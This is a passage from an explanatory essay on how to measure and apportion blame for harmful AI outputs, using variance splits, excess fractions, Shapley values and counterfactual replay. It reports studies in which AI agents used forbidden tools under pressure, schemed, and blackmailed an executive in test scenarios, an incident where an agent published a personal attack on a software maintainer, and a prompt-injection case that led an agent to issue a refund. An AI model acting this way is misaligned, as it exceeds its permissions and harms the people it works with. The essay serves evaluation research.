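A test can also vary the pressure and record how the model's behaviour changes. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, with two tools for each task. The instructions forbade one tool and described the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error. If the agent did not use the forbidden tool, it received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, which came from more senior senders and described, for example, closer deadlines or larger losses. The run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or the messages ran out.

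| | Misuse before any pressure | Misuse by the end | Average pressure level at misuse | Most that repetition alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 2.5 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 1.8 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 5.8 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 2.3 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 1.1 | 99.8% |

The two Gemini models look almost equally bad by the end of the test, but without pressure Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool ten times as often as the other. That difference matters a great deal to an operator whose tasks are mostly routine. GPT-4o tended to fail late, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to fail almost immediately. The average pressure level at failure counts only runs that ended in misuse, so Claude Sonnet 4's low figure means its few failures came early.

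The last column is a check on the method. Each level gives the agent another chance to use the forbidden tool, so misuse would accumulate even if the messages had no effect. If the 13 chances (the starting level and the 12 messages) were independent, the total misuse rate would then be at most 1 − (1 − p)¹³, where p is the rate before any pressure. Of the 12 models that Sehwag and colleagues tested, only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeded this limit. Pressure may well have affected the others too, but a rising total can't prove it. Sending some agents 12 neutral messages instead would help separate the effect of pressure from that of repetition.

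*MemeEconomy* (2026) compared misconduct by ten models in separate runs under normal conditions and under economic desperation. The misconduct rate rose in all ten under desperation, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The increases ranged from 6.9 points for Mistral Small to 26.3 for Qwen3-235B.

The kind of pressure matters as well as the amount. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) switched several factors on and off across 400 scenarios and found that giving a model an explicit long-term goal increased scheming the most. Threats about the consequences of failure often led models to reason about scheming without doing it. The researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed, so the comparisons are more informative than the absolute rates. In *GAIN* (2026), people followed a workplace norm 71.8% of the time without pressure and 42% to 52% with it. GPT-5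 reacted to pressure mostly by referring the decision to a human more often.

A pressure curve can also be combined with information about real use:

expected rate of misbehaviour = Σ w(s) p(s)

Here w(s) is the share of real tasks that involve situation s, and p(s) is the chance that the model misbehaves in it. A staged test estimates p(s) for one situation but not w(s). As with the one-in-a-million insult, a contrived scenario that hardly any user encounters can still matter on a busy service.

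Pressure can also arise in real situations, without a tester. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) points out that pressure can build up during a task as following the rules takes more time or resources. Lynch and colleagues cite a real incident in which a volunteer who maintains the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it shows that agents can act against people outside staged tests.

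### The comparison with entrapment

American courts face a similar problem when an undercover agent persuades someone to commit a crime. In the leading case, *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), a man had ordered child pornography by post after 26 months of government mailings. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution hadn't proved that he was predisposed to break the law independently of the government's actions. It held that the state may not "implant in an innocent person's mind the disposition to commit a criminal act".

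This approach focuses on the defendant. A rival approach, which a Chan Robles legal reference page traces through several separate and dissenting opinions, focuses on whether the inducement created a substantial risk that the person tempted would offend. Both approaches make sense for the blackmail test. The control runs address predisposition, and running 16 models through the same scenario gives some idea of how strong the inducement was.

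The comparison fails in an important respect, because the Court had to infer from other evidence what Jacobson would have done without the 26 months of mailings, while a tester can rerun the model and see. The tester can remove the threat, weaken it or add an honest alternative, as many times as the budget allows, and each run starts with no memory of the last.

Entrapment is a defence against punishment, and it succeeds or fails as a whole. A tester isn't deciding whether to punish the model, and an operator needs to know how the model behaves with and without inducement. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed the executive when it faced only the threat, but did so in 80% of runs when it also had a conflicting goal. An operator could supply that goal with one careless sentence in its instructions to the model.

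## Dividing harmful outputs into percentage shares

GPT-4.1's blackmail required both a model that would do it and an operator's instruction that gave it a conflicting goal. Researchers commonly calculate the percentage due to each factor in one of two ways. One divides up the variation in outputs across many models, prompts and attempts, and the other estimates how much of the risk would disappear if one factor changed. The two methods can give very different answers for the same model and prompt.

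### Splitting the variance

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. It is the average squared distance from their mean. Let Y be 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and suppose someone picks a model and a prompt at random and makes one attempt. If p is the elicitation probability for that pair, the law of total variance gives

variance of Y = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

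The first term is the part due to sampling, because p(1 − p) is the variance between attempts with the same model and prompt. The second term comes from differences between the pairs. If every model receives the same mix of prompts, that term splits into three parts. The model's part is the variance of the models' averages over all prompts, the prompt's part is the variance of the prompts' averages over all models, and the interaction is the remainder. The interaction is large when some prompts work much better on some models than on others. Each part divided by the total is a share, and the shares add up to 100%.

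Separating the effect of sampling randomness from the interaction between prompt and model requires several runs of each prompt-model pair, across a wide range of pairs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on this kind of analysis, points out that repeated runs of one prompt on one model show only how consistent that model's outputs are for that prompt.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) met both requirements in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They gave 12 models ten versions of a prompt asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and drew 100 answers from each of the 120 model-prompt pairs. A program rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5. The researchers also counted the ideas in each answer, a measure they call fluency.

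| | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The interaction figure for fluency is the remainder after subtracting the other three. The models, prompts and answers were the same in both columns, but the prompt's share is nearly nine times as large for originality as for fluency. Haase and colleagues note that none of their prompts asked for a particular number of ideas. If one had asked for exactly three, the prompt's share of fluency would presumably have been much larger. The originality score was also an average over all the ideas in an answer, typically dozens, which evens out some of the random variation from sampling.

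The labels are loose too. "Model" includes the provider's default settings and any hidden instructions, and "sampling" includes the effects of server traffic.

Other studies have looked at different outputs. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that typos, rewordings and other changes that preserve a question's meaning accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a given model answered correctly. They ran each version once, so that figure may include some variance from sampling. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models survey questions about values. For 49 of 117 model-question pairs, the combined variation from seeds and wording exceeded the variation between models.

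### Splits for harmful outputs

Few studies have divided the variance in harmful outputs by source. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models, two of which were among the 11, judged the answers for problems such as bias and misinformation. The prompt accounted for 25.8% of the variance in the harm score and the model for 13.9%. The remaining 60.3% can't be divided between sampling randomness and the effect of prompts that elicit more harm from particular models, because each model answered each prompt only once.

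*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used repeated attacks and found that the harmful behaviour requested accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. This figure isn't comparable with the prompt's much smaller share in SHARP, because the study measured variance on a different scale, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p).

The judge can also account for a share. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three models judged 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions and the judges' own sampling randomness each contributed less than 0.5%. The sampling randomness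 was large for individual answers, but most of it cancels out in an average.

The model's share also depends partly on chance during training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They trained three models on each of 25 datasets, changing only the random numbers between runs, and then made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in different orders. The data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, the training run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%. The estimates are rough (the 95% interval for the data runs from 12% to 70%), but they suggest that about half of the variance between these models came from random numbers used in training.

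Chance in training mattered even more for which prompts succeeded. Success rates across prompts correlated at 0.98 between two models from the same original run. The correlation was 0.81 between separate runs on the same data and only slightly lower, 0.78, between runs on different data. A developer that treats the model's share as the result of its own decisions is therefore taking credit or blame for some chance effects. These models had only a billion parameters, so the proportions may differ for large ones.

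### The two hypothetical models

Such percentages can be calculated for the hypothetical Models A and B. Suppose each model receives half of all requests, and half of each model's requests are pressured. The four elicitation probabilities (1/5 and 1/10,000 for Model A, 1/500 and 1/1,000,000 for Model B) average 5.05%, so the total variance is 0.0505 × 0.9495, or about 0.0480. The sampling share is the average of p(1 − p), which is 0.0405, or 84.5% of the total variance.

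When two values are equally common, their variance is the square of half the difference between them. Model A averages 10.0% and Model B averages 0.1%, so the variance is 0.0495², or 0.00245. The model's share is therefore 5.1%. The same calculation gives 5.3% for the prompt, and the interaction between model and prompt accounts for another 5.1%.

Sampling accounts for a large share, even though the elicitation probabilities differ by a factor of up to 200,000, because the harmful answer is a yes-or-no outcome and never likely. If p is the probability of a harmful answer for a given model and prompt, with average p̄ and maximum P, then p² is never more than P × p, so the variance of p is at most p̄(P − p̄). The total variance is p̄(1 − p̄), so models and prompts together account for a share of at most P. The highest probability here is 1/5, so sampling accounts for at least 80% whatever the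 mix of models and prompts. A large sampling share for a rare harm follows from this arithmetic, and we can learn little from it about chatbots in particular.

The sampling share also depends greatly on the number of attempts scored and the scale used. If the score is the proportion of harmful answers in 100 attempts, the sampling variance is 100 times smaller than for a single attempt. Its share drops to about 5%, and the other three parts take 31% to 32% each. On the log-odds scale, the usual convention fixes the sampling variance of a single attempt at π²/3, or about 3.29, which makes sampling's share 14%.

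The mix of requests matters as well. In this table the models stay equally common while pressured requests become rarer.

| Pressured requests | Sampling | Prompt | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84.5% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 81.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 81.2% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96.7% | 1.7% | 0.006% | 1.6% |

In every row, Model A is 100 times as likely as Model B to give the harmful answer to any request, so replacing Model A with Model B would prevent 99% of Model A's harmful answers. But the model's share is close to zero in the bottom row, and a provider that saw only that row might conclude that the choice of model hardly matters.

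### Excess fractions

That 99% is an excess fraction, the part of a risk that disappears when one factor goes back to a baseline:

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Here p₁ is the actual risk and p₀ is the risk at the baseline. Model A gives the harmful answer to the pressured request with probability 0.2. If the baseline is Model A with the plain request, the pressured prompt accounts for (0.2 − 0.0001)/0.2, or 99.95%, of the risk. If the baseline is instead Model B with the same pressured prompt, the choice of Model A accounts for (0.2 − 0.002)/0.2, or 99%. The two fractions add up to almost 199%.

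Epidemiologists are used to shares that add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give invented rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people per year: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 for those who only drink, 4 for those who only smoke and 12 for those who do both. Among people who do both, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases (75%) and drinking for 8 of every 12 (67%).

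The total exceeds 100% because some cases are counted twice. Of the 12 cases, 1 would occur without either habit, 2 more would occur with drinking alone and 3 more with smoking alone. The other 6 require both habits, so giving up either would prevent them. These 6 count toward both smoking's total of 9 (3 + 6) and drinking's total of 8 (2 + 6). With more causes, more cases are counted repeatedly, and Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum "has no upper limit".

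One cancer can have several causes, so the percentages of cancer attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%. In the 1970s, some American government scientists estimated that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics wrongly replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most of the 100%. A provider would make the same mistake by arguing that the prompt accounts for 99.95% of the risk and the model therefore for at most 0.05%.

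In *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, Lee and Wu (2023) give the overlap its own share so that the total comes to 100%. For deaths from oesophageal cancer, the published fractions for five risk factors added up to 115.8%, apparently leaving nothing for other causes. Lee and Wu's method gives 41.9% to the five factors acting separately, about 33% to their combinations and 25.4% to everything else. The method relies on several assumptions that they admit are hard to check, including that no factor ever prevents the disease.

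The same subtraction can be applied to Model A's 0.2 chance of answering the pressured request:

| Part of the risk | Probability | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Present with Model B and the plain request | 0.000001 | 0.0005% |
| Added by Model A alone | 0.000099 | 0.05% |
| Added by the pressured prompt alone | 0.001999 | 1.0% |
| Added only by the two together | 0.197901 | 98.95% |

Nearly all the risk, 98.95%, arises only when both factors are present. (Lee and Wu use rates rather than probabilities, which would raise that figure slightly, to 99.1%.) The shares now add up to 100%, but the method provides no rule for dividing the 98.95% between the model and the prompt.

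Excess fractions are most useful when someone could restore the baseline. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that calling a fraction of disease preventable means little unless a specific intervention would lower the risk without changing anything else. A provider can replace Model A with Model B, but it can't make every user send the plain request, and a filter for pressured requests would block some innocent ones. Levine also warns that a risk factor defined broadly enough can account for nearly all cases, as when 100% of breast cancer is attributed to being over 15. Similarly, if the baseline were an empty prompt, the prompt would account for nearly all of almost any output.

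Across all of a model's users, the prompt's excess fraction also depends on what share of requests are pressured. If 1 in 100 requests to Model A is pressured, replacing those with plain ones would prevent 95% of its harmful answers. If only 1 in 10,000 is pressured, replacing them would prevent 17%.

### Bricks and mortar

Some philosophers and biologists think it is a mistake to look for shares at all. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man only mixes mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick makes no sense. Lewontin argues that when causes interact, it is impossible in principle to say how much of a single result each one produced.

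The philosopher Elliott Sober made a related distinction in his 1988 paper "Apportioning Causal Responsibility". When gravity and an electric force both act on a particle, physicists can say how much each contributes to its acceleration, because the forces add. Genes and environment don't contribute separate amounts to a plant's height. One can still ask which makes more difference across a population, but the answer depends on the population as well as the plant.

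Lewontin objected that the analysis of variance replaces the question of how much each cause contributed to an outcome with the question of how much of the variation in outcomes each cause accounts for. Its results also hold only for the particular mix of causes in the data. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that some chickens develop if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and calls it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, attributes it to diet. Similarly, a tester who sends one jailbreak to ten models will attribute all the variation in harmful outputs, apart from sampling randomness, to the model, while an operator who uses one model for every customer will attribute it to the prompt.

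The hypothetical models confirm another of Lewontin's warnings, that removing a source of variance may increase the total. The prompt's share was 5.3% when the two requests were equally common, but that figure doesn't show how the total variance would change if the prompt stopped varying. The total variance would nearly double, from 0.048 to 0.091, if everyone sent the pressured request, and would fall by 99.9% if everyone sent the plain one.

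A percentage share can also be small because opposite effects cancel out. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds (software that wraps a model in extra steps). The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. But on a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, a scaffold that splits up the question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An operator who relied on the 0.5% would miss a large change in either model.

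*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) argues that analysis of variance is badly suited even to comparing causes across a population. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples blur the distinction between statistical effects and measurable factors. That distinction matters for prompts because a large prompt share doesn't identify which words in the prompt were responsible.

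### Does a logarithmic scale help?

Lewontin's argument applies to causes that interact, and whether the model and the prompt interact depends on the scale. On the probability scale they interact strongly. Switching to the pressured request adds about 20 percentage points to Model A's risk but only 0.2 to Model B's. On a logarithmic scale they don't interact, because the pressured request multiplies the probability by 2,000 for either model, and Model A's probability is 100 times Model B's for either request. Their contributions therefore seem separable on this scale. Measured in bits, as for elicitation effort, the prompt contributes 62% of the rise from Model B's plain-request risk to Model A's pressured-request risk, and the model contributes 38%.

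This answers the claim that no division is possible, but only in a limited way. Dividing the variance of the logarithms gives 73% and 27% instead, since variance squares the differences, so two reasonable methods disagree even without any interaction. More importantly, equal steps on the logarithmic scale can mean very different numbers of harmful outputs. Replacing Model B with Model A is the same step for both requests, but it adds 99 harmful answers per million plain requests and 198,000 per million pressured ones. Haase and colleagues' interaction shares and Gringras's opposite effects also suggest that real models and prompts rarely combine this neatly, though neither study used a logarithmic scale.

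### The Shapley value

Game theory offers a way to divide the interaction without changing the scale. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a group's winnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the average amount they add to the winnings when they join the group, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

Here the "members" are Model A and the pressured prompt, and the "winnings" are the increase in risk from 0.000001 to 0.2.

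| Order of change | Added by the model | Added by the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then prompt | 0.000099 | 0.199900 |
| Prompt first, then model | 0.198000 | 0.001999 |
| Average | 0.099050 | 0.100950 |

The model gets 49.5% of the increase and the prompt 50.5%. Whichever factor changes second gets nearly all the credit, and averaging the two orders gives each factor its separate effect plus half of the interaction. The same method works with more factors, but the number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 for three factors to over 3.6 million for ten. The method also requires the risk for every combination of changed and unchanged factors. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* sets out notation for such combinations in epidemiology. Researchers in that field usually have to infer the risks, but an AI tester can measure them by running the model.

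The Shapley value is attractive because the shares always add up to the whole increase in risk, a factor that never changes the risk gets nothing, and two factors with identical effects get equal shares. But Lewontin could fairly reply that splitting the interaction in half is a convention and doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The split gives the model and the prompt almost equal shares even though one multiplies the risk by 100 and the other by 2,000.

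The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the comparison is with a mildly pressured request, which succeeds half as often as the full version on each model (1 in 10 on Model A and 1 in 1,000 on Model B). The same calculation then gives the model 75% of the increase and the prompt 25%, although Model A and the harmful request are unchanged. A provider would have reason to prefer the plain request as the baseline, while a user who thinks some pressure is normal would have reason to prefer the mildly pressured one.

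## What caused one particular output, and the part played by chance

All of these methods divide up a risk, which is a fact about many possible outputs. Someone dealing with a single harmful answer usually wants to know what caused that one. Suppose a user sends the pressured request once to Model A, which has a one in five chance of giving the harmful answer, and it does.

### The but-for test

The simplest way to check whether something was a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. In medical malpractice cases, for example, a court asks whether the patient would have been injured even without the doctor's mistake.

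The chance of the harmful answer would have been 1 in 500 with Model B and the original prompt, 1 in 10,000 with Model A and the plain request, and 1 in 5 with Model A, the original prompt and a new seed. The answer probably wouldn't have appeared in any of these cases, so the model, the prompt and the seed all pass the but-for test. The test doesn't rank them, because its only results are pass and fail.

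Whether the seed counts as a cause of a harmful output depends on how likely the model was to produce that output from the same prompt. A new seed would have prevented this harmful answer 80% of the time. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs when it faced both a threat and a goal conflict, so a new seed would have prevented the blackmail only about 4% of the time.

Developers use the same test to find out why AI agents fail. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message containing hidden instructions, decides to give a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund followed automatically from the decision before it, so it would be a mistake to blame that step. The paper's method changes one step at a time and checks whether the outcome changes. Asking a language model to find the faulty step from the record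 works much less well, with a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark.

*CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. If the later steps use new random numbers, some reruns will succeed by luck, so trying more replacements will make more steps look responsible.

### Degrees of responsibility

The but-for test gives odd results when an outcome has more causes than it needs. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so no vote passes the test. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by counting how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause. If the smallest such number is k, the cause's degree of responsibility is

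1 ÷ (k + 1)

In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's degree of responsibility is 1.

Suppose a user makes 1,000 attempts and three of them produce the dangerous instructions. Each successful attempt has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the user obtaining the instructions, because the other two would have to fail before the outcome depended on it. The 997 failed attempts each score 0. The user's decision to start asking scores 1, because none of the attempts would have happened without it.

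This measure doesn't break the tie in the single-attempt case. If changing the model, the prompt or the seed alone would have prevented the harmful answer, all three score 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility, but people also pay attention to what is unusual. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes this into account. The ranking then depends on what the comparison treats as normal. The pressured prompt stands out as the cause if most users send plain requests, and Model A does if most models refuse even under pressure.

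Many attackers stop at their first success, which complicates the role of the seed. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle. An attacker whose draw had failed would likewise have tried again. With the pressured request on Model A, another 20 attempts would have had a 98.8% chance of producing at least one success. The seed explains why a persistent attacker got the answer on that attempt, but the attacker would almost certainly have got one anyway.

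### Replaying an output with the same random numbers

Rerunning a model on a different prompt usually changes the random numbers too, so either change could have caused a different result. Keeping the random numbers the same and changing only the prompt or the model would be more informative. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) write in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* that reusing the seed isn't enough, because texts of different lengths can put the random numbers out of step with the tokens. They instead record the state of the random-number generator at each token.

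A replay also needs a rule for how the same random numbers would act on different probabilities. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed such a rule for questions like whether a patient who died would have lived under a different treatment. Each option i gets its own random number uᵢ between 0 and 1, which a formula turns into noise:

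gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

The sampler then picks the option with the largest value of

log pᵢ + gᵢ

where pᵢ is the option's probability. The noise follows a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, which makes the sampler pick each option exactly as often as its probability requires. Changing the prompt or the model changes the probabilities, but the noise stays the same.

In a simplified example, Model A's response is a single choice between the harmful answer and a refusal. The random numbers are 0.9 for the harmful answer and 0.3 for the refusal, which give noise values of 2.25 and −0.19, respectively.

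| | Total for harmful answer | Total for refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, pressured request | −1.61 + 2.25 = 0.64 | −0.22 − 0.19 = −0.41 | Harmful answer |
| Model A, plain request | −9.21 + 2.25 = −6.96 | −0.00 − 0.19 = −0.19 | Refusal |
| Model B, pressured request | −6.21 + 2.25 = −3.96 | −0.00 − 0.19 = −0.19 | Refusal |

With this draw of the noise, switching to either the plain request or Model B would have prevented the harm. Other draws can give a different result, but only about one in 2,000 of those that produce the harmful answer under pressure would also produce it for the plain request.

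Chatzi and colleagues tried replay on a small Llama model that had written a story about a sea captain called Lyra. They changed her name to Maeve and had the model continue from the end of the first sentence. With new random numbers, the story diverged after a few words. With the original random numbers, it matched the first story for a while before diverging. Lyra loses her crew and family in the original, but Maeve gets back her lost love.

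Changing a name in a prompt can alter the ending of a story, so a harmful output that disappears after an edit may not have depended on the particular words edited. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing the edit of interest with edits that shouldn't matter. For example, an investigator who suspects one threatening sentence in a prompt should also try harmless rewordings. If these remove the harm as often as deleting the threat does, the threat had no special effect.

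Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, instead changed the model, editing the weights of GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They then replayed sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. Of the replayed sentences, 54.6% named Rome and 45.4% still named Paris. The researchers hadn't recorded the original noise, so they drew noise at random from the values that would have produced each sentence. An investigator can do the same for an old output, but needs the model's probabilities, which many providers keep private.

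Replaying individual tokens can also preserve the wording of a choice but change its meaning. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, imagine a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the animal were a lion and option 2 were to confront it, token-level replay would make confronting the lion more likely, because it favours the token "2". Pona and colleagues instead preserve the meaning of the choice, such as caution. For harmful outputs, an investigator could similarly check whether the replayed answer is harmful, whatever its wording.

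### Different samplers give different answers

The main objection to replay is that two samplers with identical probabilities can still give different results for what would have happened under another prompt. Suppose a leading prompt produces a harmful answer 60% of the time and a neutral prompt does so 40% of the time. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1, and each response covers part of that range.

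One sampler always puts the harmful answer at the bottom of the range of random draws, so that answer covers 0 to 0.6 with the leading prompt and 0 to 0.4 with the neutral one. Any draw below 0.4 produces the harmful answer with either prompt, so two-thirds of the harmful answers to the leading prompt would also have occurred with the neutral one.

Another sampler puts whichever response is more likely at the bottom of the range. With the leading prompt, the harmful answer still covers 0 to 0.6, but with the neutral prompt the refusal covers that range. Every draw that led to a harmful answer would have led to a refusal with the neutral prompt, so the leading prompt was necessary every time. Counting how often each prompt produces harm can't alone distinguish these samplers, however many attempts are made. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that predict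 the effects of actions, where neither more data nor a larger model removes the ambiguity.

Oberst and Sontag knew about the problem and chose their rule partly because it excludes strange cases. With the second sampler, every draw that led to a refusal under the leading prompt would have led to harm under the neutral one, although the neutral prompt is safer. The Gumbel rule doesn't allow this, because it changes the chosen option only if some other option has become relatively more likely. In this example it agrees with the first sampler. But data on how often outputs occur can't confirm that the rule is right, and a provider's real sampler may work differently.

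Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that even a faithful replay of the real sampler would depend on irrelevant details. If the software takes its seed from the clock, what the model would have written under a different prompt could depend on whether one imagines asking on Tuesday or Wednesday. Beckers prefers to treat the draw as truly random and run the model on the other prompt. In the example, the neutral prompt produces a refusal 60% of the time, so Beckers' method gives a 60% chance that the leading prompt was necessary, compared with 33% for the first sampler and 100% for the second.

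Beckers' method is easier to use and avoids an untestable assumption. However, with this method the original output no longer provides information about what would have happened with another prompt, so the question about one output becomes a question about the other prompt's elicitation probability. Fixed random numbers are still useful for comparing models, since *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) found that sharing them can reduce the number of samples needed for a reliable comparison.

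### How likely it is that the prompt was necessary

Even without knowing the sampler, we can put limits on the answer. The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without some factor, given that both the factor and the outcome occurred. Let p₁ be the risk with the factor and p₀ the risk without it. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed that if people who have the factor are otherwise comparable with those who don't, the probability of necessity lies between

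max(0, p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ and min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

When the factor raises the risk, the lower limit on the probability of necessity is the excess fraction. The probability equals this limit if the factor never prevents an outcome that would otherwise have happened. The Gumbel rule always meets this condition when there are two options and the factor raises the risk.

| Factor | Risk with it | Risk without it | Probability that it was necessary |
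|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: pressured instead of plain request | 20% | 0.01% | 99.95–100% |
| Model A: full instead of mild pressure | 20% | 10% | 50–100% |
| Leading instead of neutral prompt | 60% | 40% | 33–100% |
| A rewording that leaves the risk unchanged | 20% | 20% | 0–100% |
| Claude Opus 4: goal conflict added to threat | 96% | 86% | 10–15% |

The pressured prompt was almost certainly necessary for Model A's harmful answer, regardless of the sampler. The same calculation gives a 99% to 100% probability that using Model A rather than Model B was necessary.

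The range is much wider when the factor raises the risk less. The rewording in the fourth row does not change the overall risk, but it could still have been necessary for every harmful answer to the reworded prompt, if it changed which random draws produced harmful answers without changing how many did.

A small rise can also leave a narrow range. Claude Opus 4 avoided blackmail in only 14% of runs without the goal conflict. If we treat the rates from the 100 runs in each condition as exact, at least 10 and at most 14 of every 96 blackmailing runs would have turned out differently without the conflict. In most of the blackmailing runs, the goal conflict made no difference because the threat was enough.

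*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing more about how a cause works can narrow the bounds on the probability that it produced a particular outcome. A language model provider would supply this kind of knowledge by disclosing how its sampler works.

The limits can mislead if the people who choose a factor differ from those who don't. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, a drug raises the death rate from 14 to 16 per 1,000 in a randomised trial. The excess fraction is only 12.5%, so the drug seems unlikely to have caused any particular death. Outside the trial, half of patients choose the drug, and 2 per 1,000 of them die, compared with 28 per 1,000 of those who avoid it.

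The trial implies that if nobody took the drug, 14 of every 1,000 patients would die. Patients who choose not to take it already account for all 14 of those deaths. So every patient who chose the drug and died would have survived without it, and the probability of necessity for them is 100%.

Something similar could happen with jailbreaks. Real users may add pressure only after the model has refused a plain request. A tester who adds the same pressure to randomly chosen requests, including many that the model would answer anyway, will find a small average effect. The pressure could still have been necessary for nearly every harmful answer that real users got after adding it.

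### Can chance carry blame?

Causing harm is different from being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But they define the degree of blame as the responsibility a person should have expected before acting, given what they knew, so each marksman's blame is 1/10. They don't offer this as a full account of moral responsibility, since it leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had.

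The same issue arises with two imaginary providers, Ash and Birch. Each runs the same model for a million conversations, and each conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that seriously harms the user. Each provider therefore has a 63% chance of harming at least one user, and there is a 47% chance that exactly one of them harms someone. If Ash harms a user and Birch doesn't, is Ash more to blame?

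The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this kind of problem famous in 1976 with a pair of papers called "Moral Luck". Nagel considered a drunk driver who swerves onto a pavement. If nobody is there, the driver is guilty of reckless driving, but if a pedestrian is there and dies, most people judge the driver much more harshly. The driver had no control over whether anyone was there, so this harsher judgement conflicts with most people's belief that nobody deserves blame for things outside their control.

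One way to resolve the conflict is to base blame only on the risk a person imposed. Ash and Birch made the same decisions with the same information, so they are equally to blame. This view also leads to more sensible practical advice, because Birch has as much reason as Ash to fix its model. If only Ash faces criticism, Birch may conclude that its model is safe.

People who think outcomes matter can reply that someone was hurt in only one of the two cases. Williams discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander would, and we would think less of him if he didn't. In the same way, Ash should apologise to the injured user and help them recover, while Birch has nobody to apologise to.

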